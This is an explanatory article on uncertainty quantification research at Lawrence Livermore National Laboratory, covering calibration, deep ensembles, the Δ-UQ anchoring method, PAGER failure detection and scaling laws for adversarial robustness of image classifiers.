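# Uncertainty quantification and trustworthy machine learning at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory

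## Why does a nuclear weapons laboratory want models that report their uncertainty?

Uncertainty quantification means estimating how far a prediction may be from the truth, and with what probability. A standard neural network that predicts a quantity, such as the pressure inside a fusion capsule, returns one number with no margin of error. Since at least 2020, researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), which designs nuclear weapons for the US government, have been building networks that also give a margin of error, and checking whether it is reliable.

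About two thirds of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's $3.25 billion in funding in fiscal year 2024 was for nuclear defense programs, according to its *Lab at a Glance* (2025). The laboratory is responsible for three weapons in the active stockpile (the W80-1, the W87-0 and the B83). Every year it has to judge whether they still meet military requirements, and that judgment ends in what the laboratory calls "a quantification of confidence". Because the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, weapon experts combine the records of old tests with computer simulations and smaller experiments. The laboratory also leads the design of the nuclear explosive part of two replacement warheads. One of them, the W87-1, will be the first warhead since 1992 with all its components newly made.

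The simulations are slow and expensive even on the laboratory's largest supercomputer, El Capitan. A surrogate is a fast model trained on a simulation's results to imitate it. In *Meaningful uncertainties from deep neural network surrogates of large-scale numerical simulations*, Anderson, Spears and colleagues (2020) gave the basic reason for wanting error bars on a surrogate's predictions. Researchers use surrogates to compare simulations with experiments. If the surrogate gives 2.0 and the experiment gives 2.3, either the simulation's physics is wrong or the surrogate has imitated the simulation badly, and researchers can't tell which without an uncertainty estimate.

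Other work at the laboratory also needs models that report their uncertainty, though the stakes differ. At the National Ignition Facility, 192 lasers compress a capsule of hydrogen. A statistical forecast preceded the shot on December 5, 2022, which released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light. In biodefense, a computer platform proposes antibodies in weeks, where conventional methods take months to years. Materials scientists use AI to look for battery and hydrogen-storage materials. A poor antibody candidate wastes some days of lab work, but a wrong judgment about a warhead is a much bigger problem and could go unnoticed for years.

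### People and money

Much of the research on uncertainty comes from the Center for Applied Scientific Computing (CASC), a division of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD), an internal fund for new ideas, is an early source of money. The laboratory says that all the stockpile advances it lists began with LDRD, and that weapons programs took over the funding once an idea showed promise. The acknowledgments in *Designing Accurate Emulators for Scientific Processes using Calibration-Driven Deep Models* (2020) also name LDRD.

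Several of the researchers have since left LLNL. Jayaraman Thiagarajan, who led much of the work on uncertainty, was there from March 2013 to July 2024 and then went to Apple, according to The Org's *Jayaraman Thiagarajan*. A newer entry, The Org's *Jay Thiagarajan*, lists him at Amazon since November 2025. Rushil Anirudh, who co-wrote many of the same papers, had moved to Amazon by 2024, according to his affiliation in *On the Use of Anchoring for Training Vision Models* by Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues. Vivek Narayanaswamy and Kowshik Thopalli were still publishing from Livermore in March 2026. Brian Spears, who co-wrote the 2020 paper on surrogates while at LLNL, worked on their use in fusion.

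Bhavya Kailkhura came to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory as an intern in 2015 and now leads the "Safe and Responsible AI" area of its Data Science Institute. In the laboratory's profile of him, *Shaping the future of responsible AI for national security and scientific discovery*, he distinguishes deliberate attacks, such as poisoned training data, from accidents in which users misjudge where a system is likely to fail. Uncertainty estimates mostly address the accidents.

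In spring 2024 the laboratory and the University of California held a joint workshop on AI safety. The University of California Livermore Collaboration Center hosted it and described the aim as aligning strategies for safe AI among universities, industry and the Department of Energy's laboratories.

### "High regret" applications and "assured" models

On its computing pages, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory calls many of its applications "high regret", meaning that "faulty decisions can risk human safety or incur significant costs". The laboratory's June 2022 article *Assured and robust…or bust* contrasts an irrelevant ad on social media, which does little harm, with an error about a danger to soldiers, which may kill someone.

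The remedy on those pages is "assured" machine learning, with rigorous guarantees on robustness, fairness and privacy. Robustness means that the output stays correct when someone corrupts or tampers with the input. Fairness means that errors do not fall unduly on one group, and privacy means that an outsider cannot recover the training data from the model. A guarantee of robustness might be a proof that changing an image by less than a certain amount cannot alter the answer. An uncertainty estimate is weaker, because it is a measurement that can itself be wrong, and it is not among the listed guarantees. An older CASC poster by Anirudh, Bhatia and colleagues, *Advancing Machine Learning for Mission-Critical Applications*, grouped uncertainty quantification with methods for explaining a model's output, as ways of creating trust, and put certified robustness under a separate heading.

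The laboratory's leaders use terms that concern an organization's conduct around a model, while CASC's terms concern properties of the model that a mathematician could prove or refute. On *AI at LLNL*, a laboratory page with material from 2026, director Kim Budil speaks of tools "deployed responsibly, securely and for meaningful mission impact". *AI in 8 Pages* (Giera, Gonzales and Donnison, 2025), a primer for California lawmakers by three LLNL authors, ties responsible AI to public literacy, transparency, safety and accountability, and discusses safeguards such as documentation, incident reports and outside risk assessments. An organization could meet all these standards and still run a network whose error bars are far too narrow.

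The difference is partly due to audience, since state legislators are unlikely to need theorems. Still, the primer's table of ten common failures has no entry for a model that reports too much confidence. It does include overfitting, with the example of a camera inspection system that stops working after someone upgrades the lighting. The example resembles the work of Brian Giera, the primer's first author, who also leads a Livermore project that inspects 3D-printed parts by camera.

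These public documents set no maximum error rate, no required accuracy for error bars, and no rule about which decisions a model may inform at which level of confidence. The closest they come is a remark by Giera and colleagues that a mistake may be acceptable in a casual email but not in a legal document. For its newer AI agents, which run complex computing jobs, the laboratory relies on human guidance and validation. It may well have internal thresholds, some of which a weapons laboratory would have obvious reasons to keep secret, but outsiders cannot check whether its models meet them.

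The work is speeding up. LLNL leads ten first-phase projects in the Genesis Mission, a federal program of AI for science that the White House launched in November 2025, and contributes to 19 more. In *Project Genesis at LLNL*, the local group Tri-Valley CAREs points out that the executive order compares the program's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative made a broader complaint in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that AI is entering nuclear systems before the safety frameworks for it exist. The piece addresses all countries with nuclear weapons and does not single out Livermore.

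### A surrogate outside its training range

Suppose a team wants to know how far a metal rod stretches under load. They run a simulation at loads from 0 to 10 kilonewtons, where the rod stretches 0.1 mm per kilonewton, and train a surrogate on the results. At 5 kilonewtons the surrogate correctly predicts 0.50 mm. It had no training runs above 10 kilonewtons, so at 14 it continues the straight line and predicts 1.4 mm. In the full simulation, the metal begins to give way at 11 kilonewtons, and at 14 the rod stretches 3.0 mm. If the surrogate also reports a margin of error, learned from the scatter among the training runs, the margin at 14 kilonewtons may still be about ±0.02 mm.

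This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Shift is hard to avoid at a laboratory whose work includes new warheads and more energetic laser shots.

The error at 14 kilonewtons reflects epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data or knowledge. More data can reduce it, and here a few simulation runs at high loads would fix the error. Now suppose the simulation gives each rod a random grain structure, so that two rods under the same load stretch by slightly different amounts. That scatter is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the process itself, and extra runs can't remove it. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) stress in their survey of the field, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, that the split between the two depends on the choice of model and inputs. For example,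 the surrogate could learn to predict the scatter if the team gave it each rod's grain structure as an input.

The two-way split works less well for language models. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues, including Thopalli and Narayanaswamy, 2026) replaces it with three sources of uncertainty: ambiguous prompts, gaps in the model's knowledge, and randomness in how the model picks its words.

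### Calibration

A model's uncertainty estimates are useful only if they are accurate. A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, of 100 predictions that it gives a 70% chance of being right, about 70 should be right. If only 50 are, the model is overconfident, and if 90 are, it is underconfident.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the predictions into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the fraction that were right, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

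ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. Say a model makes 100 predictions at 60% confidence and 100 at 90%, and 75 in each group are right. Both gaps are 0.15, so the ECE is 0.15. But put all 200 predictions in a single bin, and the average confidence is 75%, the accuracy is 75%, and the ECE falls to zero. The model hasn't changed at all. This is an extreme case of a weakness that Gillis and Trappenberg note, the measure's sensitivity to the choice of bins. A low ECE can also go with a useless model: one that gives every rod in a batch the same 5% chance of breaking is perfectly calibrated if 5% break, and it can't tell anyone which ones.

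Scores can also pick out the likely errors and still be badly calibrated. Taparia and colleagues sorted trivia questions by two uncertainty scores. The model failed on 17% of the questions where both scores were low and 83% of those where both were high, yet the calibration error was highest, at 0.635, in the group with the lowest scores.

For a surrogate that predicts a quantity, the equivalent check is coverage. If the errors follow a bell curve, a band of one standard deviation either side of the prediction should contain the true value about 68% of the time, and a band of two about 95%. In *Emulation of the final r-process abundance pattern with a neural network* (2024), an astrophysics paper on the formation of heavy elements, the bands contained 80–94% and 98–99% of 10,000 test calculations, so they were too wide. For a high-regret decision, bands that are too wide are better than bands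 that are too narrow, but they can hide a real disagreement between simulation and experiment.

A model that is well calibrated on familiar data may be poorly calibrated on unfamiliar data. Engineers can use held-out examples to rescale a trained model's confidence, but Gillis and Trappenberg report that this works for inputs like those examples and can leave the model confidently wrong under distribution shift. Conformal prediction guarantees that its intervals contain the true value at least, say, 90% of the time, but only if the test cases are statistically interchangeable with the calibration cases. The rod at 14 kilonewtons does not meet that condition, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

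### Deep ensembles

The standard comparison for any new method is the deep ensemble, several networks trained from different random starts, whose disagreement serves as the uncertainty estimate. Where there is plenty of data, the networks have to agree with it and so with each other. Elsewhere nothing holds them together. Each network m can report a mean μ_m and a variance σ_m² for the same input, and the total variance of the ensemble then has two parts:

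total variance = average of the σ_m² + variance of the μ_m

The average of the σ_m² estimates the aleatoric part, and the variance of the μ_m the epistemic part.

Suppose five networks predict 0.49, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 mm for the rod at 5 kilonewtons, and 1.1, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.9 mm at 14. The standard deviation of their predictions rises more than fortyfold, from about 0.006 to 0.27 mm, which is a clear warning that the predictions at 14 kilonewtons are less reliable. But their average there is 1.46 mm, more than five standard deviations below the true value of 3.0 mm, so the spread badly understates the error. Networks can also agree on a wrong answer, in which case the spread gives no warning. Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues (2024) found in *PAGER* that uncertainty estimates are necessary for detecting failures but not sufficient on their own.

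Deep ensembles have nonetheless beaten most rivals in independent benchmarks. Gillis and Trappenberg favor the explanation that networks trained from separate starting points reach different solutions, whereas many methods that need less computation explore small variations on one solution. Monte Carlo dropout, for instance, switches off random parts of a single network and measures how much the output changes, and it tends to underestimate uncertainty far from the training data. According to the survey, however, the lead of ensembles shrinks once each member is properly calibrated, and some of their benefit can be had with less computation.

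An ensemble of M networks takes M times the computation, memory and storage of one. Five networks is a common choice, and adding more brings diminishing returns. Training five is only an inconvenience for a small surrogate, but it may be impractical for a model that occupies a supercomputer for weeks. Δ-UQ, the laboratory's own method, is designed to get a comparable spread of answers from a single network.

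## How can a single network estimate its own uncertainty?

The networks in a deep ensemble disagree because they start with different random weights. In *Single Model Uncertainty Estimation via Stochastic Data Centering*, Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues (2022) found that a more trivial change also makes networks disagree. They gave every network the same starting weights and the same examples, but subtracted a different constant from each network's inputs. For the stretched rod, this would mean training one network on the loads minus 3 kilonewtons and another on the loads minus 7. The problem stays the same, since adding the constant back recovers the original inputs. Yet the trained networks gave slightly different predictions, and in a demonstration with 20 data points and 20 networks, they disagreed most where there were no data.

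### Why a shift changes what a network learns

Many networks are built from units whose output is zero on one side of a boundary and rises in a straight line on the other. Early in training, these boundaries are at particular positions relative to zero. Subtracting a constant from the data changes where the data lies relative to the boundaries, so the network ends up learning a slightly different curve. The network could undo the shift by adjusting its internal offsets, but training doesn't guarantee that it will do so exactly.

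For very wide networks, the neural tangent kernel makes this precise. The kernel measures how strongly a training step on one input changes the prediction at another:

K(x_i, x_j) = E_θ ⟨∂f(x_i)/∂θ, ∂f(x_j)/∂θ⟩

Here f is the network, θ its weights, and E_θ an average over random starting weights. As the width goes to infinity and the training steps shrink to zero, the trained network's predictions approach those of a regression with this kernel. For a simple two-layer network and inputs of length 1, Thiagarajan and colleagues use the form

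K(x_i, x_j) = (1/2π) (x_i·x_j) (π − arccos(x_i·x_j))

The inputs enter only through their dot product, and so through the angle between them as seen from zero. Subtracting c moves the zero point:

(x_i − c)·(x_j − c) = x_i·x_j − c·(x_i + x_j − c)

The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), for example, are at right angles, so K is 0 and a training step on one has no effect on the other. Subtracting c = (−1, 0) from both gives (2, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45° apart and have a K of about 0.27 when scaled back to length 1. If the kernel were "shift-invariant", meaning that it depended only on the difference between two inputs, the subtraction would not change K and all the networks would be identical.

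The regression formula also explains why the disagreement appears away from the data. With training inputs X, known answers Y and an untrained network f_0, the prediction at x is

f(x) = f_0(x) − K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (f_0(X) − Y)

If x is a training input, the kernel terms cancel and the prediction is the known answer, whatever the kernel. Networks with different kernels therefore agree at the training points and can differ only elsewhere. The derivation relies on infinite width and some series approximations, and it doesn't show that the spread between networks matches their real errors, which has to be tested by experiment.

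### From many networks to one

Twenty shifted networks cost as much to train as any other ensemble of twenty. Δ-UQ gets by with one, because the constant becomes part of the input. This technique is called anchoring, and the constant is the reference, or anchor. The steps are:

1. For each training input x, pick another training example c at random and form the pair [c, x − c].
2. Train the network as usual to predict the answer y from the pair, with a fresh c each time x comes round. Only the first layer has to change, because it now takes twice as many numbers.
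3. To make a prediction for a new input, pair it with K references, typically 10 to 20, and run the network once for each.
4. Take the mean of the outputs as the prediction and their standard deviation as the epistemic uncertainty.

In symbols:

μ = (1/K) Σ f([c_k, x − c_k])

σ = √( Σ (f([c_k, x − c_k]) − μ)² / (K − 1) )

Suppose a network has learned to double numbers between 0 and 6, and the new input is x = 5. With references 1, 3 and 4, the pairs are [1, 4], [3, 2] and [4, 1]. If the outputs are 10.2, 9.8 and 10.3, the prediction is 10.1 and the uncertainty is 0.26. For x = 20, the pairs are [1, 19], [3, 17] and [4, 16], but the network was not trained on differences larger than 6. The outputs might be 33, 38 and 43, for a prediction of 38 and an uncertainty of 5.

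The outputs agree at 5 because the network has seen inputs like it with many references, always with the same right answer. At 20 it has had no such training. But nothing guarantees a spread there either, as a simplified analysis by Huang, Wendt and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncertainty in machine learning on nuclear binding energy*, makes clear. Say a unit in the first layer puts weight a on the reference and weight b on the difference. It computes

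a·c + b·(x − c) = b·x + (a − b)·c

If training happens to make a and b equal throughout the layer, the reference cancels out, and the reported uncertainty is zero everywhere.

The choice of x − c dates from the first version of the method, *Δ-UQ* (Anirudh and Thiagarajan, 2021). *Δ-UQ* compared several ways of building the pair, using decision trees fitted to standard test functions. With the pair [c, x], a model can ignore c, and the uncertainties were only weakly correlated with the actual errors (rank correlations of 0.04 to 0.12). With x − c, the correlations were 0.31 to 0.53. Subtracting two references raised the correlations slightly but made the predictions less accurate.

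In 2021 Anirudh and Thiagarajan held that the spread captured total uncertainty, including the aleatoric part, but the 2022 paper claims only the epistemic part. In one of its tests the spread shrank almost to zero as the number of training examples rose from 5 to 200, as epistemic uncertainty should. If the 2022 interpretation is right, anyone who uses Δ-UQ on a noisy process has to estimate the noise separately and add it.

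A single network takes less training and storage than an ensemble, but prediction doesn't take less computation. Using ten references requires ten passes through the network, twice as many as an ensemble of five requires. The method works well for a surrogate that is slow to train and quick to run.

### The 2022 experiments

The main tests ran ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Anchoring left the network's accuracy on clean images unchanged at 76.1%, while a deep ensemble reached 78.1%.

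One test used uncertainty alone to tell heavily blurred photographs from clean ones. The score was AUROC, the percentage chance that a random blurred image gets a higher uncertainty than a random clean one, so 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Δ-UQ scored 97.49, Monte Carlo dropout 96.38 and deep ensembles 95.49. The margins are small, and Δ-UQ may have benefited from its training, because Thiagarajan and colleagues distorted the reference images in every tenth batch, partly by blurring them.

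The calibration results look stronger. The team applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as fog and noise, at the highest severity. The mean calibration error was 0.044 for Δ-UQ, 0.088 for deep ensembles and 0.194 for an untreated network. The next-best method, which was trained with an explicit calibration objective, had an error of 0.054.

These figures depend on an extra step, in which the team used the uncertainty to rescale the predictions:

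μ_calibrated = μ (1 − σ̄)

Here μ is the network's raw scores for the classes, before they become probabilities, and σ̄ is the average spread across classes, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If two classes have scores of 4 and 0, the first has a probability of 98%. With a σ̄ of 0.5, the scores shrink to 2 and 0, and that probability falls to 88%. Accuracy doesn't change, because the classes stay in the same order.

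Without rescaling, Δ-UQ would not have beaten the ensemble. Averaging over the references alone gave the anchored network a calibration error of 0.110, better than the untreated network's but worse than the ensemble's. Thiagarajan and colleagues don't report results for an ensemble rescaled by its own spread, so the comparison doesn't show whether the references give a better spread or whether rescaling would help any method. Rescaling is also awkward to use because it requires a smallest and a largest spread from some set of images. The confidence in one image therefore depends on which others are in the set.

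Deep ensembles and Δ-UQ were practically tied on the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes and so also reflects accuracy. Lower scores are better. Deep ensembles had a slightly lower median (0.922 against 0.925), and Δ-UQ had a slightly lower mean (0.887 against 0.888).

The third set of experiments, which is closer to engineering design, involves finding the highest point of an unknown function in as few evaluations as possible. Each evaluation stands for an expensive simulation or experiment. An algorithm starts from 5 or 10 points and picks each further point using the surrogate's prediction and its uncertainty. Δ-UQ ranked first on all 20 problems, ahead of deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, Bayesian networks and Gaussian processes. Its lead was largest in problems with many dimensions. On the eight-dimensional Ackley function, it scored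 0.36 and deep ensembles scored 0.11. Some of its leads were no larger than the noise, and all 20 functions are textbook formulas that take almost no computation to evaluate.

On nine small regression datasets, a more routine test, Δ-UQ had the best average rank of five methods but came first on only three.

### The shortcut and its repair

In 2024 the Livermore group reported a weakness in its own method. CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, has 50,000 training images and so about 1.25 billion possible pairs of image and reference. Training covers only a tiny fraction of these pairs, and Narayanaswamy and colleagues argued that the network may therefore learn a shortcut and predict from the difference x − c alone. This can't work in general because different inputs can give the same difference. An input of 5 and a reference of 1 differ by 4, as do an input of 10 and a reference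 of 6.

Their evidence for the shortcut was indirect. If the network made good use of the references, a larger and more varied set should help. But when they increased the set from 5 images to all 50,000, accuracy on corrupted images hardly changed. Anchoring beat standard training by only about 0.5 to 1 percentage point on average. Averaging over ten references at prediction time, or searching for the best one, didn't help either.

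The fix, called reference masking, replaces the reference with zeros in a fifth to a quarter of the training batches and leaves the difference unchanged, so the network receives [0, x − c]. The training target for these batches is an equal probability for every class. This penalizes the network for making a confident prediction from the difference alone.

On CIFAR-100-C, a corrupted version of CIFAR-100, accuracy at the highest severity was 34.13% with standard training, 34.79% with plain anchoring and 38.66% with masked anchoring. At the lowest severity, masking gained only 1.4 points over standard training. Masking also raised the accuracy of four larger networks on the most severely corrupted ImageNet photographs by 1.5 to 3.4 points, while lowering accuracy on clean images by at most 0.3 points. Other robustness methods can achieve much more. PixMix, which blends training images with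 complex patterns, raised CIFAR-100-C accuracy to 58.57% without anchoring, and adding masked anchoring raised it by only one more point.

These gains support the idea that plain anchoring made poor use of the references, but they are little evidence about Δ-UQ's error bars. Narayanaswamy and colleagues used a single reference for each prediction, so their predictions had no spread from which to compute error bars. Masking is also designed for classification. A surrogate that predicts a pressure has no classes over which to spread its probability, so masking would need a different target.

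### Graphs and extrapolation

Many scientific data come as graphs, such as the atoms of a molecule and the bonds that join them. Graphs differ in size, so one can't be subtracted from another. *Accurate and Scalable Estimation of Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks* (Trivedi, Heimann and colleagues, 2023), a collaboration between the University of Michigan and Livermore, therefore moves the subtraction inside the network. In the simplest version of the method, G-ΔUQ, the network condenses each graph into a list of numbers and then applies anchoring to that list. This version also works with an already trained network, since only the final classifier needs retraining.

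Under distribution shift, G-ΔUQ had lower calibration error than the competing methods, including deep ensembles, in seven of eight cases. Trivedi, Heimann and colleagues (2024) also combined anchoring with ensembles in a revised version of the paper. On graphs made from rotated images of handwritten digits, the average calibration error was 0.038 for a plain network, 0.026 for an ensemble, 0.018 for one anchored network and 0.014 for an ensemble of anchored networks. Anchoring can therefore improve an ensemble's calibration when there is enough computing power to use one.

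Outlier detection was less reliable. Anchoring lowered the AUROC from 46.6 to 32.8 on one dataset of artificial graphs, although the network without anchoring already did worse than guessing. In the 2023 version, the team suspected that the network had learned shortcuts on this dataset. The group published its fix for shortcuts on images a year later.

*Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023), a paper from MIT and other universities, uses the same pair of reference and difference for nearly the opposite purpose. Δ-UQ treats an unfamiliar pair as a sign of uncertainty, whereas this method looks for a reference that makes the difference familiar, in order to predict well outside the training range. For example, if a surrogate trained on loads from 0 to 10 kilonewtons is queried at 14, a reference of 1 gives a difference of 13, which never occurred in training. A reference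 of 8 gives a difference of 6, and both of those values did occur in training, though not together.

They prove that the error on such new combinations stays within a fixed multiple of the training error if certain conditions hold. The main condition is that the true answer can be written as a product f(x − c)·g(c), where f and g are short lists of numbers. Training examples must also cover enough of the other combinations. A straight line meets the main condition, so the method would probably predict 1.4 mm for the rod at 14 kilonewtons, like an ordinary surrogate. It cannot learn from loads below 10 kilonewtons that the metal gives way at 11.

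### Has anyone else tested Δ-UQ?

No group outside the laboratory and its collaborators appears to have published a direct test of Δ-UQ against competing methods. *Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library and benchmark with more than 20 uncertainty methods, but its table of methods does not include Δ-UQ. Neither does the timeline of methods in the 2026 survey by Gillis and Trappenberg, where the "Anchored Ensembles" listed are an unrelated technique from 2020. The inventors of Δ-UQ and their co-authors have produced much of the later work on anchoring, including PAGER, the failure-detection method of Thiagarajan and colleagues.

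Outside evidence on similar methods gives some reason for caution. *Single-model uncertainty quantification in neural network potentials does not consistently outperform model ensembles* (Tan, Urata and colleagues, 2023) compared ways of estimating uncertainty in predicted forces between atoms and found that the single-network methods tested had no consistent advantage over ensembles.

Huang and colleagues ran the most informative recent test of Δ-UQ. It is only partly independent, because their group is also at Livermore and thanks two of Δ-UQ's inventors for discussions. They trained a network to predict the binding energy of atomic nuclei from their numbers of protons and neutrons, using calculated energies for 2,789 nuclei, and tested it on about 7,300 others whose calculated energies were also known. For comparison, they trained 2,789 separate networks, one for each reference available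 to Δ-UQ.

The two methods gave similar uncertainties up to about five nuclei from the training data. Eight nuclei away, the ensemble's uncertainty was about three times as large as Δ-UQ's, and far from the data it was ten to a hundred or more times as large. In the four plotted slices of the nuclear chart, Δ-UQ's band of three standard deviations still contained the calculated values, though this is a more lenient check than coverage at one or two standard deviations.

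Huang and colleagues conclude that the ensemble greatly overestimates the uncertainty because it includes networks that converged on poor solutions. Yet they also found that these networks reproduced the training data well. If thousands of networks fit the known nuclei but disagree wildly about distant ones, the wide band may accurately reflect how little the data constrain the predictions. Δ-UQ's narrow band was wide enough here, but it would be riskier than the wide one in a case like the rod, where the behavior changes just outside the training range. Δ-UQ's band also grew very quickly away from the data when the team trained on measured energies instead of calculated ones.

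## How does the laboratory find out where a model will fail?

A model's error bars can be narrow where its errors are large. Thiagarajan and colleagues demonstrated this in *PAGER* (2024) with a curve that follows y = x², except between x = 2.25 and x = 3.01, where it runs 20 lower. The training data for their anchored network had a gap from about 2.2 to 2.7, which included the start of the drop. The network's predictions in the gap were far from the true values, yet their spread across references, which is Δ-UQ's measure of uncertainty, stayed low.

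Conversely, the spread may be wide far from the training data even though the model extrapolates well. PAGER therefore adds a second measure, the non-conformity score, which estimates how badly a new input fits the input–output relation seen in training.

### Reverse anchoring

Nobody has the right answer for a new input, so nobody can check the prediction there directly. PAGER gets around this by swapping the roles of the new input and the reference. Δ-UQ predicts the answer for a new input x from a training example r, using the pair [r, x − r]. Reverse anchoring makes x the reference and predicts the answer for r, using the pair [x, r − x]. The correct answer for r, written y_r, is in the training data. The score is the largest error over a set of training examples, for instance 100 random ones:

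Score 1(x) = max over r of |y_r − F([x, r − x])|

where F is the anchored network. Take again a network that has learned to double numbers between 0 and 6. For x = 5 and the training examples 1, 3 and 4, the pairs are [5, −4], [5, −2] and [5, −1], and the right answers are 2, 6 and 8. If the outputs are 2.1, 5.8 and 8.1, the largest error is 0.2, and that is the score. For x = 20 the pairs are [20, −19], [20, −17] and [20, −16]. The outputs might be 9, 12 and 13, for a score of 7.

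The formula doesn't use the true value at x, which limits what it can detect. If a second curve passed through the same training points but behaved differently in the gap, the network, the pairs and the known answers would all be the same, so the score at 2.5 would be too. A high score means that x fits poorly with the training data, which often goes with a large error, but the score can't detect a drop in the curve that the training data doesn't reflect.

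Far from the training data, the reverse predictions may all be bad, and Score 1 then can't separate risky inputs from very risky ones. Score 2 instead measures how far an optimizer has to move x, step by step, to reach a point from which the network predicts the known answers. An autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct its inputs, keeps the new point close to realistic data. For 1,000 test points, Score 2 took 40.9 seconds on one graphics processor and Score 1 took 1.55 seconds.

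### Four levels of risk

PAGER sorts the test inputs by uncertainty and by non-conformity. In each case the lowest quarter counts as low, the middle half as moderate and the highest quarter as high. The two together give four levels, of which "in distribution" is the safest:

| | Low or moderate non-conformity | High non-conformity |
|---|---|---|
| Low uncertainty | In distribution | Low risk |
| Moderate uncertainty | Low risk | Moderate risk |
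| High uncertainty | Moderate risk | High risk |

The main measure of success is the rate of missed failures, which is the percentage of inputs in the two safer levels whose true errors are among the largest fifth in the whole test set. Assigning labels at random would give a rate of about 20%.

The main rival was DEUP, which trains a second model to predict the first one's errors. On a rapidly oscillating curve, sin(x)·cos(5x)·cos(22x), the rate of missed failures was 2.40% for PAGER with Score 1, 11.80% for anchored uncertainty alone and 27.13% for DEUP, which is worse than random. On the curve with the hidden drop, the example that motivates the method, the rates were 5.61%, 5.95% and 6.19%. The difference between PAGER and DEUP there is about one of the 200 test points. Score 1 hardly reduced missed failures on this curve, but it did reduce false alarms, meaning inputs in the two riskier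 levels whose errors were among the smallest fifth, from 5.05% with uncertainty alone to 2.67%.

Thiagarajan and colleagues also tested the methods on nine regression datasets with between 2 and 32,000 input dimensions. In one version of the test, they removed the examples whose answers fell between the 30th and 60th percentiles from the training data. On a dataset about controlling the ailerons of an F-16, PAGER missed 0.91% of the failures and DEUP missed 14.39%. On the largest dataset, which concerns how drugs bind to their targets, PAGER missed 9.26% and DEUP 16.51%. DEUP did slightly better on Levy, an artificial function, where it missed 9.25% and PAGER 10.86%. Thiagarajan and colleagues describe the reduction in errors as more than 50%, but with Score 1, missed failures fell by that much on only four of the nine datasets.

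The two measures work better together. In a test where the network had to estimate a photograph's angle of rotation, uncertainty alone missed 13.45% of failures and non-conformity alone missed 13.24%. Combined, they missed 10.38%, and false alarms fell from about 13% to 5%.

PAGER's lead over DEUP shrinks when more data is available. In a separate comparison on the rotated photographs, adding more examples with known answers cut DEUP's missed failures from 14.90% to 4.64%, and PAGER's only from 3.34% to 2.59%. The experiments did not include deep ensembles, so they don't show whether an ensemble would have caught the same failures.

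### What the labels mean for a batch of inputs

PAGER sets its thresholds from the batch of inputs it is sorting, so its labels are relative. It always puts the quarter of the batch with the highest uncertainty in "moderate risk" or "high risk", even if every prediction is excellent. It also puts at least half of any batch in the two safer levels, "in distribution" and "low risk". These inputs include the whole low-uncertainty quarter and at least half of the moderate-uncertainty group, because only a quarter of the batch can have high non-conformity. If a team ran the rod surrogate on 100 loads that were all beyond the point where the metal gives way, PAGER would still mark at least 50 of them "in distribution" or "low risk".

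The rate of missed failures has the same property, because the worst fifth of a test set count as failures however small or large their errors are. Thiagarajan and colleagues chose a relative scheme because the tolerable error differs between applications. Users can move the thresholds, for example to flag only the riskiest few percent, but the result is still a ranking. To decide whether a prediction is good enough to use, an engineer needs a fixed threshold tied to a tolerable error, and setting one requires some examples with known answers.

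According to LLNL's article on the paper, its scientists were beginning to use PAGER in large simulations where a surrogate replaces the fine-scale calculations. When PAGER detects a failure, the simulation runs the physics code for that time step and then goes back to the surrogate. A false alarm only wastes some computing time, whereas a missed failure may spoil all the later steps. A running simulation produces its inputs one step at a time, so the thresholds for detecting failure would presumably have to be set in advance. The article gives no results from this use.

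### Deliberate attacks

PAGER is meant for accidents. An attacker can search for a model's weak points on purpose, for example by changing the pixels of an image so slightly that a person hardly notices and the model gives a wrong answer. The usual defense is adversarial training, which attacks the images during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly anyway. In symbols, it looks for the weights θ that minimize

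average over (x, y) of max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y), with every |δ_i| ≤ 8/255

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, δ is the attacker's change to the pixels, and L measures how wrong the network's answer is. The limit of 8/255 is about 3% of the full range of brightness.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and two colleagues, all at Livermore, investigated why this problem remains unsolved even on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The best networks classify nearly 100% of the unaltered photographs correctly, but the record under attack was 71%. That record had risen from 44% over six years, according to *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023), which Bhavya Kailkhura of LLNL co-wrote.

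The Livermore team trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million artificial images of varying quality, and fitted formulas such as

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights in the network and D the number of training images. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. Better images lower both B and E. The fitted formulas showed that earlier teams had used networks that were too large and too few images. With a better balance, a network less than a third the size of the previous record holder reached 71.59% for the same training computation. A larger training run reached 73.71%, a new record at the time.

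The formulas predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90% as computation increases, and that reaching human level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. That forecast is a long extrapolation, because the record-setting run used only a little over 10²¹ operations.

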